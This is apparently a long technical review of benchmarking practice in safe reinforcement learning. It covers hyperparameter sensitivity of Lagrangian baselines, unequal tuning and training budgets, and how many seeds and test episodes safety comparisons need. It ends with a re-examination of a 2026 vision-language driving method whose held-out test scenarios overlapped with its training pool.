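Giving every algorithm the same settings sounds like a fair solution. Another part of the sweep shows why it isn't. The entropy coefficient sets the size of a bonus for keeping the policy's actions random, which encourages exploration. On Point Push, it had opposite effects on the two algorithms:

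| Entropy coefficient | PPO-Lagrangian return | FOCOPS return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 53.5 |
| 0.005 (default) | 25.3 | 50.3 |
| 0.02 | 70.1 | 29.3 |

With no bonus, FOCOPS earns eleven times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, though its cost of 26.4 is over the limit. With a bonus coefficient of 0.02, PPO-Lagrangian earns more than twice as much as FOCOPS. Two papers could therefore each truthfully report identical settings for both algorithms and reach opposite conclusions about which one earns more.

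A smaller clip and a larger entropy bonus both slow the policy's shift towards a few favoured actions. PPO-Lagrangian may have been converging on a mediocre way of pushing the block before exploring better ones. Tomilin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Why return changed and cost did not

The costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit on Point Goal and Point Push in nearly every configuration. This is because the Lagrangian update stops changing the multiplier λ only when the cost J_C equals the limit d, or when λ is 0 and the cost is below d. Neither condition depends on the clip, the entropy bonus or the return. If the limit binds and training converges, the cost ends up near the limit of 25 whether the robot pushes the block well or badly. FOCOPS adjusts its multiplier in a similar way.

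This makes poor tuning hard to spot. A reader who sees a baseline with a cost of 24.6 under a limit of 25 may assume it ran properly, even though better tuning could have tripled its return.

PPO-Lagrangian's feedback did not always keep cost within the limit. On Reacher Reach, its cost rose to 32.0 without the entropy bonus. P3O was less reliable, with a cost of 32.2 on that task in its basic configuration and 49.8 with a lower learning rate. P3O's penalty applies only once the estimated cost exceeds the limit, which may be why its cost tended to settle slightly above the limit of 25 on Point Push.

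Sauté was the most sensitive method to tuning. It adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's input and penalizes the agent for exceeding it. It doesn't raise that penalty when the average cost is too high, so the cost depends on its other settings, including a discount factor for the budget. On Point Goal, raising this factor from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the cost from 93.6 to 0.2 and the return from 34.6 to −0.6.

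The method looked much better in the paper that introduced it, *Saute RL* (2022). Its average cost during training on the Car Goal task was 0.22, against 16.65 for TRPO-Lagrangian, and its return was only slightly lower (2.81 against 2.91). The tasks differ, so the settings may not explain the whole difference from the CRAX results, but they can clearly produce a difference that large.

### PID-Lagrangian and its reputation

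PID-Lagrangian began as a repair for the oscillations of the ordinary Lagrangian method. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues observed that the ordinary update is a form of integral control, which reacts only to the accumulated error. They added two terms from PID control, a standard technique in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · I + K_D · Δ)

Here e is the current excess cost (J_C − d), I is the accumulated excess, and Δ is the latest rise in cost, or 0 if cost fell. The researcher chooses the three weights K_P, K_I and K_D.

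Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost falls from 40 to 30. With K_I = 0.01 and the other weights at 0, the accumulated excess goes from 15 to 20, so λ rises from 0.15 to 0.20 even though the policy is becoming safer. With K_P = 0.02 as well, λ starts higher but falls from 0.45 to 0.30, so the penalty decreases as the cost approaches the limit.

Stooke and colleagues also showed mathematically why this reduces oscillation. In a simplified problem with one adjustable parameter x and an excess cost g(x), the ordinary method follows the equation of a spring with friction:

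x″ + A·x′ + α·g(x)·g′(x) = 0

In this equation, x″ and x′ are the acceleration and speed of x during training, g′(x) is the slope of the excess cost, A is the friction, and α is the step size for λ. The proportional term, with strength β, changes the friction from A to A + β·g′(x)². Because a square is never negative, this term can only add friction.

The 2020 PID-Lagrangian paper reported a new state of the art on Safety Gym and less sensitivity to hyperparameters. Later evidence is mixed. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning.

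In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO with many fixed values of the penalty weight λ on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They compared the best fixed value for each task with the ordinary automatic update and with PID. The best value differed from task to task. The ordinary update matched it on Circle and Goal and did better on Button and Push, probably because changing the penalty during training alters how the policy learns. PID reduced the oscillations but did not consistently improve the final result.

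A longer version of the study added four tasks in which robots run under a speed limit. With a cost limit of 25, only one of the two methods, the ordinary update or PID, met the cost limit on three of these tasks, and which one met it varied by task. The best method on a given task also changed with the cost limit.

These results show that PID is not a reliable improvement at a standard setting, but they are weaker evidence of how good it can be, because PID was itself only lightly tuned. In the longer version, Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of weights, with K_D at 0, and acknowledged this limitation.

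The 2020 claim that PID-Lagrangian is robust is better supported for cost than for return. In CRAX's sweeps, the method's cost usually stayed close to the limit, but its return on Point Push ranged from 4.0 to 81.4. The claim may also be weaker with several cost limits at once. In *LOCU* (2026), only a narrow range of weights kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits.

Papers on new methods still use both Lagrangian versions as baselines. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report up to 74% fewer safety violations and attribute the older methods' problems partly to sensitivity to their parameters. If they are right about the cause, the size of the improvement depends on which parameters the older methods had. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise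 Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that PID often fails to beat the ordinary update, but they cite earlier work for this, so it isn't another independent test.

### Tuning the wrong part of the baseline

Software libraries make default settings easy to reuse. The example code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe algorithms, sets the cost limit to 25 and the multiplier's learning rate to 0.035. Spoor and colleagues also used 0.035. But OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a similar page for another library, warns that these algorithms are sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. Setting either too high may reduce the return, and setting them too low may cause the agent to exceed the cost limit.

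The same learning rate can also have different effects in different code. CRAX's default multiplier learning rate is 3, far above 0.035, but CRAX applies it to the cost per step. In a 1,000-step episode, that amounts to 0.003 for each unit of episode cost.

On CRAX, the multiplier's learning rate mattered less than PPO's ordinary settings. Tomilin and colleagues tried rates of 3, 10 and 30 for PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push and got returns of 32.1, 39.4 and 23.7, with costs between 24.9 and 25.2. Across this tenfold range, the return varied by a factor of less than two, while changing PPO's clip setting more than tripled it. A team that tunes only the safety part of a baseline may therefore miss most of the possible improvement.

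### Equal steps, unequal training

Papers often give every algorithm the same number of environment steps, but this can still favour some algorithms because they learn at different speeds. In CRAX's main runs, P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight level 1 tasks, so a shorter experiment would tend to favour P3O.

Training length may reverse a ranking. With default settings on Point Push, PID-Lagrangian beat PPO-Lagrangian 31.4 to 25.3 after 300 million steps. In the sweep with 500 million steps, PPO-Lagrangian won 32.1 to 20.8. Each figure comes from only three seeds, so chance could also explain the reversal.

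The choice of budget matters most when a paper compares on-policy and off-policy methods. Off-policy methods such as SAC reuse old experience, so they can learn more from a small number of steps than on-policy methods such as PPO, which learn only from fresh experience.

A recent paper shows how many choices this involves. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, introduced RADPO, an off-policy method that predicts how likely the agent is to incur a cost and how soon, and reduces the reward accordingly. They tested it on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with six seeds. Each algorithm trained for 3 million steps on the four navigation tasks and one running task, and for about 1 million on the other five.

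RADPO had a higher return and a lower cost than every baseline on both Circle tasks, and the highest return on both Goal tasks. Simsir and colleagues tuned five of its settings separately for each task, including the weight of the safety penalty, which ranged from 0.025 to 2.4. They did not tune PPO-Lagrangian this way. Its multiplier had the commonly used learning rate of 0.035, and they shortened its usual training on the navigation tasks to 3 million steps, or 150 rounds of data collection. Ray and colleagues had trained PPO-Lagrangian for 10 million steps on similar tasks in 2019.

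RADPO's advantage over PPO-Lagrangian on these tasks is therefore weak evidence for the new method. Its advantage over two off-policy baselines, SAC-Lagrangian and CAL, is more informative, because off-policy methods suit short training and Simsir and colleagues adapted both to the tasks. But even here the amount of learning differed. This table shows how many times each method updated its networks per environment step on the navigation tasks:

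| Method | Updates per step |
|---|---|
| RADPO | 1 on three tasks, 0.25 on Point Goal |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.25 |
| CAL | 0.25 |
| ALGD | 10 |

RADPO made four times as many updates as SAC-Lagrangian and CAL on three of the four tasks. ALGD, another recent method that generates actions by gradually removing noise, made at least ten times as many as RADPO. On Point Goal, ALGD took 139.8 milliseconds per environment step and RADPO took 4.1, so 3 million steps take almost five days with ALGD and about three and a half hours with RADPO. The paper gave both methods the same number of steps. With equal computing time, RADPO could have trained for about 34 times as many steps as ALGD.

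Tomilin and colleagues also compared the two families, with a far larger budget of 500 million steps each for SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. They set a cost limit of 25 for both methods and had SAC reuse each piece of experience 16 times on average. Neither method was better overall on the four tasks tested. SAC-Lagrangian did much better on Humanoid Height, with a return of 4,988 against 2,719, and slightly better on Reacher Reach. PPO-Lagrangian did better on Point Goal and Ant Velocity.

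SAC-Lagrangian's costs on those last two tasks were only 5.4 and 0.4, so it used little of its allowance, and its settings may have made it too cautious. Unconstrained SAC was also slower than PPO on Reacher Reach, taking 41 minutes compared with 13. Comparing the two at equal steps favours SAC when steps are hard to collect, as they are on a physical robot, but equal computing time favours PPO in a fast simulator.

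### The same algorithm in different code

Implementations of the same algorithm can perform differently. Tomilin and colleagues compared CRAX's version of PPO-Lagrangian with OmniSafe's on Ant Velocity, a running task that they could match closely between CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. Both versions reached a return of about 3,000 with a cost around the limit of 25, but CRAX's leveled off after about 1 million steps and OmniSafe's after 1.9 million. A comparison that stopped at 1 million steps would therefore have made OmniSafe's version look much weaker.

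CRAX and OmniSafe differed in their physics, network sizes and handling of extreme actions. CRAX squeezes each action into the allowed range before the simulator receives it. OmniSafe can produce actions outside that range, and the reward function penalises their full size before the simulator clips them. At the start of training, this gave OmniSafe's version a return of about −175, compared with −10 for CRAX's, but the gap later closed.

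Shared code removes many of these differences. Simsir and colleagues used one code base for all methods except ALGD and RESPO, a method that aims for zero cost. For those two, they ran the code that the original teams had released. ALGD's released code contains an extra term that its paper doesn't mention. Without that term the method learned nothing useful, so a baseline rebuilt from the paper alone would have failed.

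Running a baseline from its released code can also cause problems if the task changes. ALGD's own navigation experiments used the same layout in every episode, 400-step episodes and a cost limit of 10. Simsir and colleagues used new layouts, 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25, but kept ALGD's original hyperparameters.

In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) rebuilt four existing methods and their own new one in a single off-policy program and tested them on six tasks, including driving. The shared program rules out differences in data handling as an explanation for the results, but not unequal tuning, and the team had an incentive to tune its own method more carefully.

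### Missing rule-based baselines in driving

A paper can also make a new method look good by leaving out a strong competitor, which in driving may not use learning at all. In the highway experiments by Yan and colleagues, the rule-based expert was far better than the Lagrangian method at avoiding collisions once other cars forced their way into its lane. Without the expert in the table, the Lagrangian method would have looked like a much stronger baseline than it was.

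Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues made this point for nuPlan in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). They started with IDM, the car-following formula behind nuPlan's reactive traffic. A planner that followed the centre of the lane at the speed set by IDM scored 76 with replayed traffic and 77 with reactive traffic on the Val14 benchmark.

They then built a stronger planner, PDM-Closed, on the same formula. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates a few seconds of each of the 15 resulting plans, rates them on collisions, progress and comfort, and follows the best one. It scored 93 with replayed traffic and 92 with reactive traffic. A version with a small learned component won the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

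Two years later, CaRL scored 91.3 and 90.6, which would put it first in a table of learned planners alone, but PDM-Closed was still slightly ahead. Beating other learned planners is therefore not enough to establish progress on this benchmark. PDM-Closed's lead doesn't mean that simple rules are enough for real roads, because it chooses its plans by criteria close to those that nuPlan uses for scoring, and it receives a map and the exact positions of other road users.

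### How much tuning is fair

The main objection to tuning every baseline as carefully as one's own method is the computing time it takes. Tomilin and colleagues varied five general settings of PPO-Lagrangian, with three values each. Changing one setting at a time gives 11 configurations, or 99 runs with three seeds and three tasks, for a total of almost 30 billion steps. At the speed they measured for PPO on Reacher Reach, these runs would take about 13 hours on one graphics processor. At 20,000 steps per second, the most that Safety-Gymnasium reached in their tests, the same runs would take 17 days for this one algorithm.

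In this sweep, a smaller clip and a larger entropy bonus each helped PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push, but no run combined them. Testing every combination would take 243 configurations instead of 11. The longer study by Spoor and colleagues needed 2,480 training runs for eight tasks, which they estimated at 148 days on a 16-core processor, and it still included only one set of PID weights.

Researchers can also reasonably disagree about what equal tuning means. If every algorithm gets 20 trials, a method with two settings can be tuned much more thoroughly than one with six. If every setting gets the same number of values, the method with six settings gets far more trials. Neither rule counts the informal tuning a team does while developing its own method.

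Testing algorithms on their default settings can also be justified. Someone who wants to use an algorithm may not have the time or computing power to tune it, so a method that works well without adjustment has an advantage. CRAX's main table uses one configuration per algorithm across all tasks, so it is useful evidence about which methods work well without tuning. But this reasoning justifies an untuned baseline only if the new method also runs on fixed settings. It doesn't justify comparing RADPO, whose settings were chosen for each task, with an untuned PPO-Lagrangian.

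## How many seeds and episodes a safety comparison needs

Even when every method is tuned equally well, repeating an experiment gives different results. Training with a new seed produces a different policy, and testing the same policy on new episodes produces a different number of collisions. More training runs reduce the uncertainty due to seeds and more test episodes reduce the uncertainty due to episodes, but neither can replace the other.

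### Why 1,000 episodes can amount to three observations

Suppose a team trains three policies with one algorithm and tests them on 1,000 episodes, about 333 each. The policies crash in 1%, 2% and 6% of their episodes, so the average is 3%, or 30 collisions in total. If these were 1,000 independent observations of the algorithm, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) would be √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or 0.54 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from 1.9% to 4.1%.

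But 20 of the 30 collisions come from one policy. Its episodes share whatever flaws it learned, so they are weak evidence of what the next training run would produce. The algorithm has had only three independent trials, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points and a standard error of 2.6/√3 = 1.5. For three values, the usual 95% interval (Student's t) extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, or ±6.6 points, so the algorithm's true collision rate could be anywhere from almost 0 to nearly 10%.

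In general, with S policies and m test episodes for each:

variance of the average = τ²/S + σ²/(S·m)

Here τ is the standard deviation between policies, and σ is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. Extra episodes shrink only the second term. Someone who plans to use one particular policy can ignore τ, because the 333 episodes are independent observations of that policy. But a claim that one algorithm is safer than another has to account for τ, because it also covers policies that nobody has trained yet.

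Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured variation between training seeds and between rounds of testing for two neural networks in a small grid world, one with memory and one without. Each network was trained with 30 seeds, and each trained policy went through three extra rounds of testing. Only a quarter of the variation in the gap between the networks came from testing, so detecting a true gap of 5 points in success rate would still take 36 seeds with three rounds of testing, compared with 43 with one.

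A yes-or-no verdict was much noisier than the success rate. A run "acquired" the task if its success rate passed a threshold twice in a row, and retesting the same saved policies changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would take 93 seeds, compared with 11 for a 10-point difference in success rate. The grid world has no safety constraint, but CRAX's "safe" label also depends on a threshold, and many of the costs in CRAX are within a fraction of a point of the limit.

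The choice of test maps added a third source of variation. On a fixed set of 64 maps, 21 seeds would be enough to measure the gap to within 5 points. Generalizing to new maps with the same precision would take 178 seeds, so Reveron-Fonseca recommends testing on more maps instead of adding seeds. In a driving simulator, the equivalent would be more scenarios.

### Two papers that changed the statistics

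Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). A paper comparing two methods with five seeds each could therefore report a significant improvement that was due only to the seeds.

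Results also depended on the implementation. One library's version of TRPO averaged a return of 3,576 on HalfCheetah, and another's averaged 1,046. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the second library did better, with 2,965 to the first's 2,021. Henderson and colleagues also listed how many runs seven earlier papers had used. Five used between three and nine, and two reported only their best few. Reporting the best two of five runs raises the expected score by about 0.8 standard deviations if scores follow a normal distribution.

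Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. With 100 runs, one algorithm looked better than another with a higher published score. Estimating the median score precisely took 50 to 100 runs, more than most research groups can run, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended two tools for learning more from a few runs.

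One is the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest. The other is the stratified bootstrap, a way to calculate a confidence interval:

1. For each task, draw N scores at random from its N runs, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the overall average, or interquartile mean, from the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

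The intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. For example, with three runs of a single task, there are 27 equally likely ways to draw three scores with replacement, and one of them picks the lowest score every time. Its probability, 3.7%, is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are symmetrically distributed, all three fall on the same side of the true mean 25% of the time, so this "95% interval" contains it only 75% of the time.

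The interquartile mean can hide dangerous policies because it discards the best and worst quarters of runs. Suppose eight policies have collision rates of 1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 40%. The mean is 6.5%, but the interquartile mean is 1.75%. Milosevic and colleagues used interquartile means for both cost and reward to summarize Safety Gymnasium results. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended plotting the distribution of all runs, which would show the policy that crashes in 40% of episodes.

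### The CRAX seed study

For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight algorithms, including unconstrained PPO, with 20 seeds on each of the eight level 1 tasks. Each run lasted 500 million steps. They then calculated how wide the 95% interval would be with fewer seeds. On average, its half-width was about 90% of the mean at two seeds, 40% at three and 22% at five.

They concluded that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. Whether five are enough depends on the size of the difference between the methods being compared. If two methods each have a half-width of 22%, the half-width for the difference between them is about 22% × √2 = 31%, so a 10% improvement would be too small to distinguish from noise. The averages also combine reward and cost, so they don't show how many seeds a comparison of cost alone would need.

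At ten seeds, the half-width was around 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but around 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. According to the paper, it is about 30% for the hardest tasks even at 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally fails to learn a useful policy.

On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. A confidence interval estimates the spread from the runs, and if scores follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of three runs will be less than half the true value 22% of the time. Student's t corrects for this by using a larger multiplier when there are few runs, but it can't account for a kind of failure that didn't occur in any of them.

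Suppose an algorithm produces a policy with a cost of about 20 in 80% of runs and 200 in the rest. Its average cost is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 200 = 56. The chance that three runs all avoid the failure is 0.8³, or 51%. Three such runs might have costs of 19, 20 and 21, which give an interval of 20 ± 2.5. This interval is entirely below a limit of 25, even though the algorithm's true average is more than twice the limit.

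### The arithmetic of rare collisions

Rare collisions require many episodes even when only one policy is being tested. If a policy crashes with probability p in each independent episode, the chance of no collisions in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 episodes without a collision, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is 2.95%, so the policy could still plausibly crash once in 34 episodes. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 collision-free episodes, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Methods that tie at 100% collision-free episodes, as three did in the highway experiment by Yan and colleagues, can still have different true collision rates.

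Comparing two methods takes more episodes still. The standard formula for the number of episodes per method is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall in collision rate from 2% to 1%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099)/0.0001, or about 2,300 episodes per method. With that many episodes, we would expect about 46 collisions from one method and 23 from the other.

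| True collision rates | Episodes needed per method |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 5% and 3% | 1,500 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

Safer methods are therefore harder to compare. If each method is tested for only 100 episodes, one with a true collision rate of 1% would have at least as many collisions as one with a true rate of 2% about 39% of the time.

These figures treat every episode as an independent observation of the method. Now suppose each method trains S policies, shares N test episodes equally among them, and has a standard deviation of τ between its policies' true collision rates. The requirement becomes:

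(τ₁² + τ₂²)/S + (v₁ + v₂)/N ≤ (p₁ − p₂)²/7.85

where v = p(1 − p) − τ² is the variance that remains between episodes of the same policy. As an illustration, let τ be half of each method's average rate, so 1 point for the 2% method and 0.5 points for the 1% method.

| Policies per method | Total episodes needed per method |
|---|---|
| 3 | no number is enough |
| 10 | 120,000 |
| 20 | 4,500 |
| 50 | 2,900 |

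With nine policies or fewer, the first term alone exceeds the right-hand side, so even unlimited testing can't reach 80% power. Going from 10 to 20 policies reduces the number of episodes needed by over 100,000. The formula also slightly overstates power when there are few policies, because it assumes τ is known.

### Severe episodes that an average hides

An average cost of 25 can come from 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or from a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of forty and none in the rest, so a comparison also needs a measure of how much episodes differ. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) proposes the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between an episode's return and the median return.

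That measure is designed to resist outliers, so it can miss the episodes that matter for safety. The next table applies it and two measures from finance to cost. Value at risk at 10% is the lowest cost that at most 10% of episodes exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 10% is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes.

| Measure | Policy A: cost 20 in every episode | Policy B: cost 400 in 5% of episodes, otherwise 0 |
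|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 20 | 20 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 0 |
| Value at risk (10%) | 20 | 0 |
| CVaR (10%) | 20 | 200 |

Only CVaR shows that B is the more dangerous policy. B even scores better on value at risk, which ignores how bad the worst episodes are. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a value-at-risk constraint, which limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold. Cantelli's inequality bounds that probability using only the mean and standard deviation. For example, if a policy's cost has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, at most 5²/(5² + 15²) = 10% of episodes can cost 25 or more.

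*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) evaluated standard expected-cost algorithms and found substantial violations in which the average cost was within the limit but the CVaR at 10% was above it. On the two tasks with the worst tails, both a new tail-focused method and ordinary Lagrangian methods trained with a lower cost limit brought the CVaR within the limit without greatly reducing the return. On the navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little return or were too rare to bring the tail under control.

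The success of the lower limit matters for comparisons between algorithms. *BCPPO* (2026), which introduces another tail-focused method, notes that the usual baselines constrain only the mean cost. If a paper scores these baselines on CVaR, its new method has the advantage of training on the test measure. The comparison is fairer when it includes another tail-focused method, as it does in *BCPPO*, and rerunning the baselines with a lower limit would also make it fairer.

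Tail measures also use the data less efficiently. CVaR at 10% averages only the worst ten of 100 episodes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises that tail measures depend on the number of tail samples per run, not the number of runs. That is right for judging a single policy, but a claim about an algorithm still needs several training runs. CRAX tests each policy on 128 episodes, so the worst tenth contains about 13. If one episode in 1,000 is disastrous, a test of 128 episodes will include no disasters 88% of the time.

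### How many seeds recent papers use

Safety Gym's original results used three seeds, and some papers from 2026 still do. The last column gives the chance that all of a method's runs succeed if each run has a one-in-five chance of failing.

| Paper | Seeds per method | Chance of missing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Milosevic and colleagues, walking tasks | 3 | 51% |
| *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for power grids | 5 | 33% |
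| Simsir and colleagues | 6 | 26% |
| Tomilin and colleagues, main results | 10 | 11% |
| Tomilin and colleagues, seed study | 20 | 1% |

This is a small sample, but only the seed study is likely to detect such a failure. Failures at this rate do occur. In one of Milosevic and colleagues' walking experiments, one of three runs failed on a simulated human with 90 muscles.

The number of test episodes varies too. *PowerZooJax* uses 10 to 50 per seed. Milosevic and colleagues used ten per seed to score how closely the simulated walking resembled human walking. They repeated this every 200,000 steps of a 100-million-step run and reported the point with the best average. Picking the best of about 500 noisy scores tends to overstate performance, although they treated the competing method the same way.

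Confirming small improvements would take far more seeds than any of these papers used. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculated from its own runs that confirming a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per method, and a gain of 2 points about 100. Results on safe-control tasks may vary more or less across seeds than those runs did, but halving the gain always quadruples the number of seeds needed.

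Running more seeds does not account for the randomness of tuning. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that researchers usually tune an algorithm once and then run several seeds with the chosen settings. The resulting interval covers only the randomness of training, so a second team that repeated the whole process could choose different settings and get a result outside it.

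## A 2026 driving result re-examined by its authors

Tetteh and Fleming invented a driving method in 2026 and also published the best evidence against it. In June, *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reported that an image model could make a driving agent safer by detecting danger before a collision. In September, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reported an improvement in a different traffic setting but no sign of advance warning. In October, in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, they replaced part of the method with a fixed number, and the method worked about as well.

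### How the method works

The method adds an image model to PPO-Lagrangian. A simulator charges cost only once the car has hit something, whereas a picture can show a barrier while there is still time to brake. The image model is CLIP, a network from OpenAI that measures how well a caption fits an image. It is "frozen", which means that training the driver never changes it. In the MetaDrive experiments of the September paper, the method has six steps:

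1. The policy receives 259 numbers about the car and its surroundings and chooses the steering and acceleration. It never receives a picture.
2. Every fourth step, the simulator draws the scene from above and CLIP compares the picture with eight captions. Four describe safe driving ("the car is navigating traffic safely with proper spacing") and four describe danger ("the car is about to crash into another vehicle").
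3. The average similarity to the safe captions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the safe score. The danger captions give a danger score in the same way.
4. A confidence weight κ grows with the gap between the two averages. If m is the safe average minus the danger average before rescaling, κ = |2/(1 + e^(−100m)) − 1|. A gap of 0.01 gives κ = 0.46, and a gap of 0.04 gives κ = 0.96.
5. The reward for the step goes up by 0.1 × κ × the safe score.
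6. After each round of training, the multiplier λ responds to (J_C − d) + 0.01 × (average danger score − 0.5) instead of J_C − d alone.

Step 6 was the intended early warning. If the pictures looked dangerous before the car hit anything, λ would rise sooner.

### What the June paper claimed

The main test in the June paper was FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a race car follows a walled track past barriers. The method had a return of 31.8 and a cost of 22.5, and four of its five seeds finished within the cost limit of 25. Constrained algorithms without the image model had returns close to zero. Tetteh and Fleming concluded that only their method stayed within the limit while making real progress.

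They also compared it with PPO-Lagrangian on three MetaDrive settings. They called an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the limit. On Medium, the catastrophe rate fell from 41% to 26%, with five seeds per method and 20 test episodes per seed. It rose from 30% to 35% on Easy and fell from 33% to 31% on Hard, and they counted neither change as an effect. They attributed the difference between Medium and Hard to visibility, because merging vehicles on Medium stay in view for several steps before a crash, while junctions on Hard hide other vehicles until it is too late. This explanation assumes the forward-facing camera described in the June paper, but the two later papers describe a view from above, where a junction would hide very little.

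The 95% confidence interval for Medium ran from −26 to −5 percentage points. It came from resampling episodes, which treats 100 episodes as 100 independent trials of the algorithm. But catastrophe rates varied widely between seeds, from 15% to 60% for PPO-Lagrangian and from 15% to 40% for the new method. Counting each seed as one observation gives an interval of about −40 to +10 points, which includes zero. The June result was therefore weak even if the test scenarios were sound.

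### A correction that left the overlap in place

Tetteh and Fleming trained on a pool of MetaDrive scenarios numbered from 0 and tested on seeds 10000 to 10019, which they intended as new roads. But a seed outside the pool doesn't produce a new scenario. According to the June paper, MetaDrive divides the seed by the number of scenarios in the pool and uses the remainder. (The later papers place this step in the evaluation procedure.)

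The default pool has 100 scenarios, so seed 10007 becomes scenario 7, which is in the training pool. Tetteh and Fleming noticed this in June. They blamed it for an earlier result in which both methods had a catastrophe rate of about 40%, and they enlarged the pool to 10,000. They wrote that the test seeds would now lead to "genuinely unseen scenarios". The remainders show otherwise:

| Test seed | Scenario with a pool of 100 | Scenario with a pool of 10,000 |
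|---|---|---|
| 10000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10007 | 7 | 7 |
| 10019 | 19 | 19 |

Each of the 20 test seeds leads to the same scenario before and after the correction. Changing the pool size N would not have helped, because dividing a seed by N always leaves a remainder between 0 and N − 1, and those numbers correspond to the training scenarios. A proper held-out test has to generate scenarios from outside that range.

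The September paper acknowledges that every test scenario is in the training pool of 10,000. In October, Tetteh and Fleming checked one case and found that, with traffic fixed, a run requested as scenario 10007 was bit-for-bit identical to a run of scenario 7.

The larger pool made it less likely that a policy had trained on a particular test road. A million training steps contain at least 1,000 episodes, since none lasts longer than 1,000 steps. If 1,000 episodes draw their scenarios at random, a given scenario is almost certain to come up in a pool of 100 but has only about a 10% chance in a pool of 10,000. Shorter episodes would raise the 10% figure, because training would include more of them. Tetteh and Fleming did not record which scenarios training used, so nobody can measure the actual overlap.

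The June and September papers also conflict over which results had the correction. The June paper gives a pool of 10,000 for the fall from 41% to 26%, but the September paper attributes the same figures to an evaluation with a pool of 100. The test scenarios are the same either way, but the amount of practice on them could be very different.

Comparisons between methods are still valid despite this error, because every method had the same overlap. However, the results do not support claims about unfamiliar roads, although the June paper presented them as evidence of generalisation. The absolute catastrophe rates are probably also too low.

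The second defect was that MetaDrive randomly generated new vehicles at every reset, even when the scenario number stayed the same. When Tetteh and Fleming ran the same policy twice on the same scenario, the two runs differed at all 1,000 steps, but they were identical with random traffic switched off. The earlier evaluation had also reused one simulator for many episodes, so each episode could depend on the ones before it.

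Random traffic doesn't favour either method, so averages over many episodes are still usable. But two methods tested on the same 20 seeds faced different traffic, so comparing them episode by episode would be meaningless. From September, Tetteh and Fleming used fixed traffic for testing and started a new simulator for each episode.

### The September results

For the September paper, Tetteh and Fleming tested each policy on 50 episodes and increased the seeds on Hard to ten per method. They kept three seeds on Easy and five on Medium. The table shows the catastrophe rate for PPO-Lagrangian first and the new method second. The intervals are in percentage points and come from resampling seeds, not episodes.

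| Setting | June | September | 95% interval for the September change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% → 35% | 14.0% → 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 41% → 26% | 26.0% → 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 33% → 31% | 31.6% → 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |

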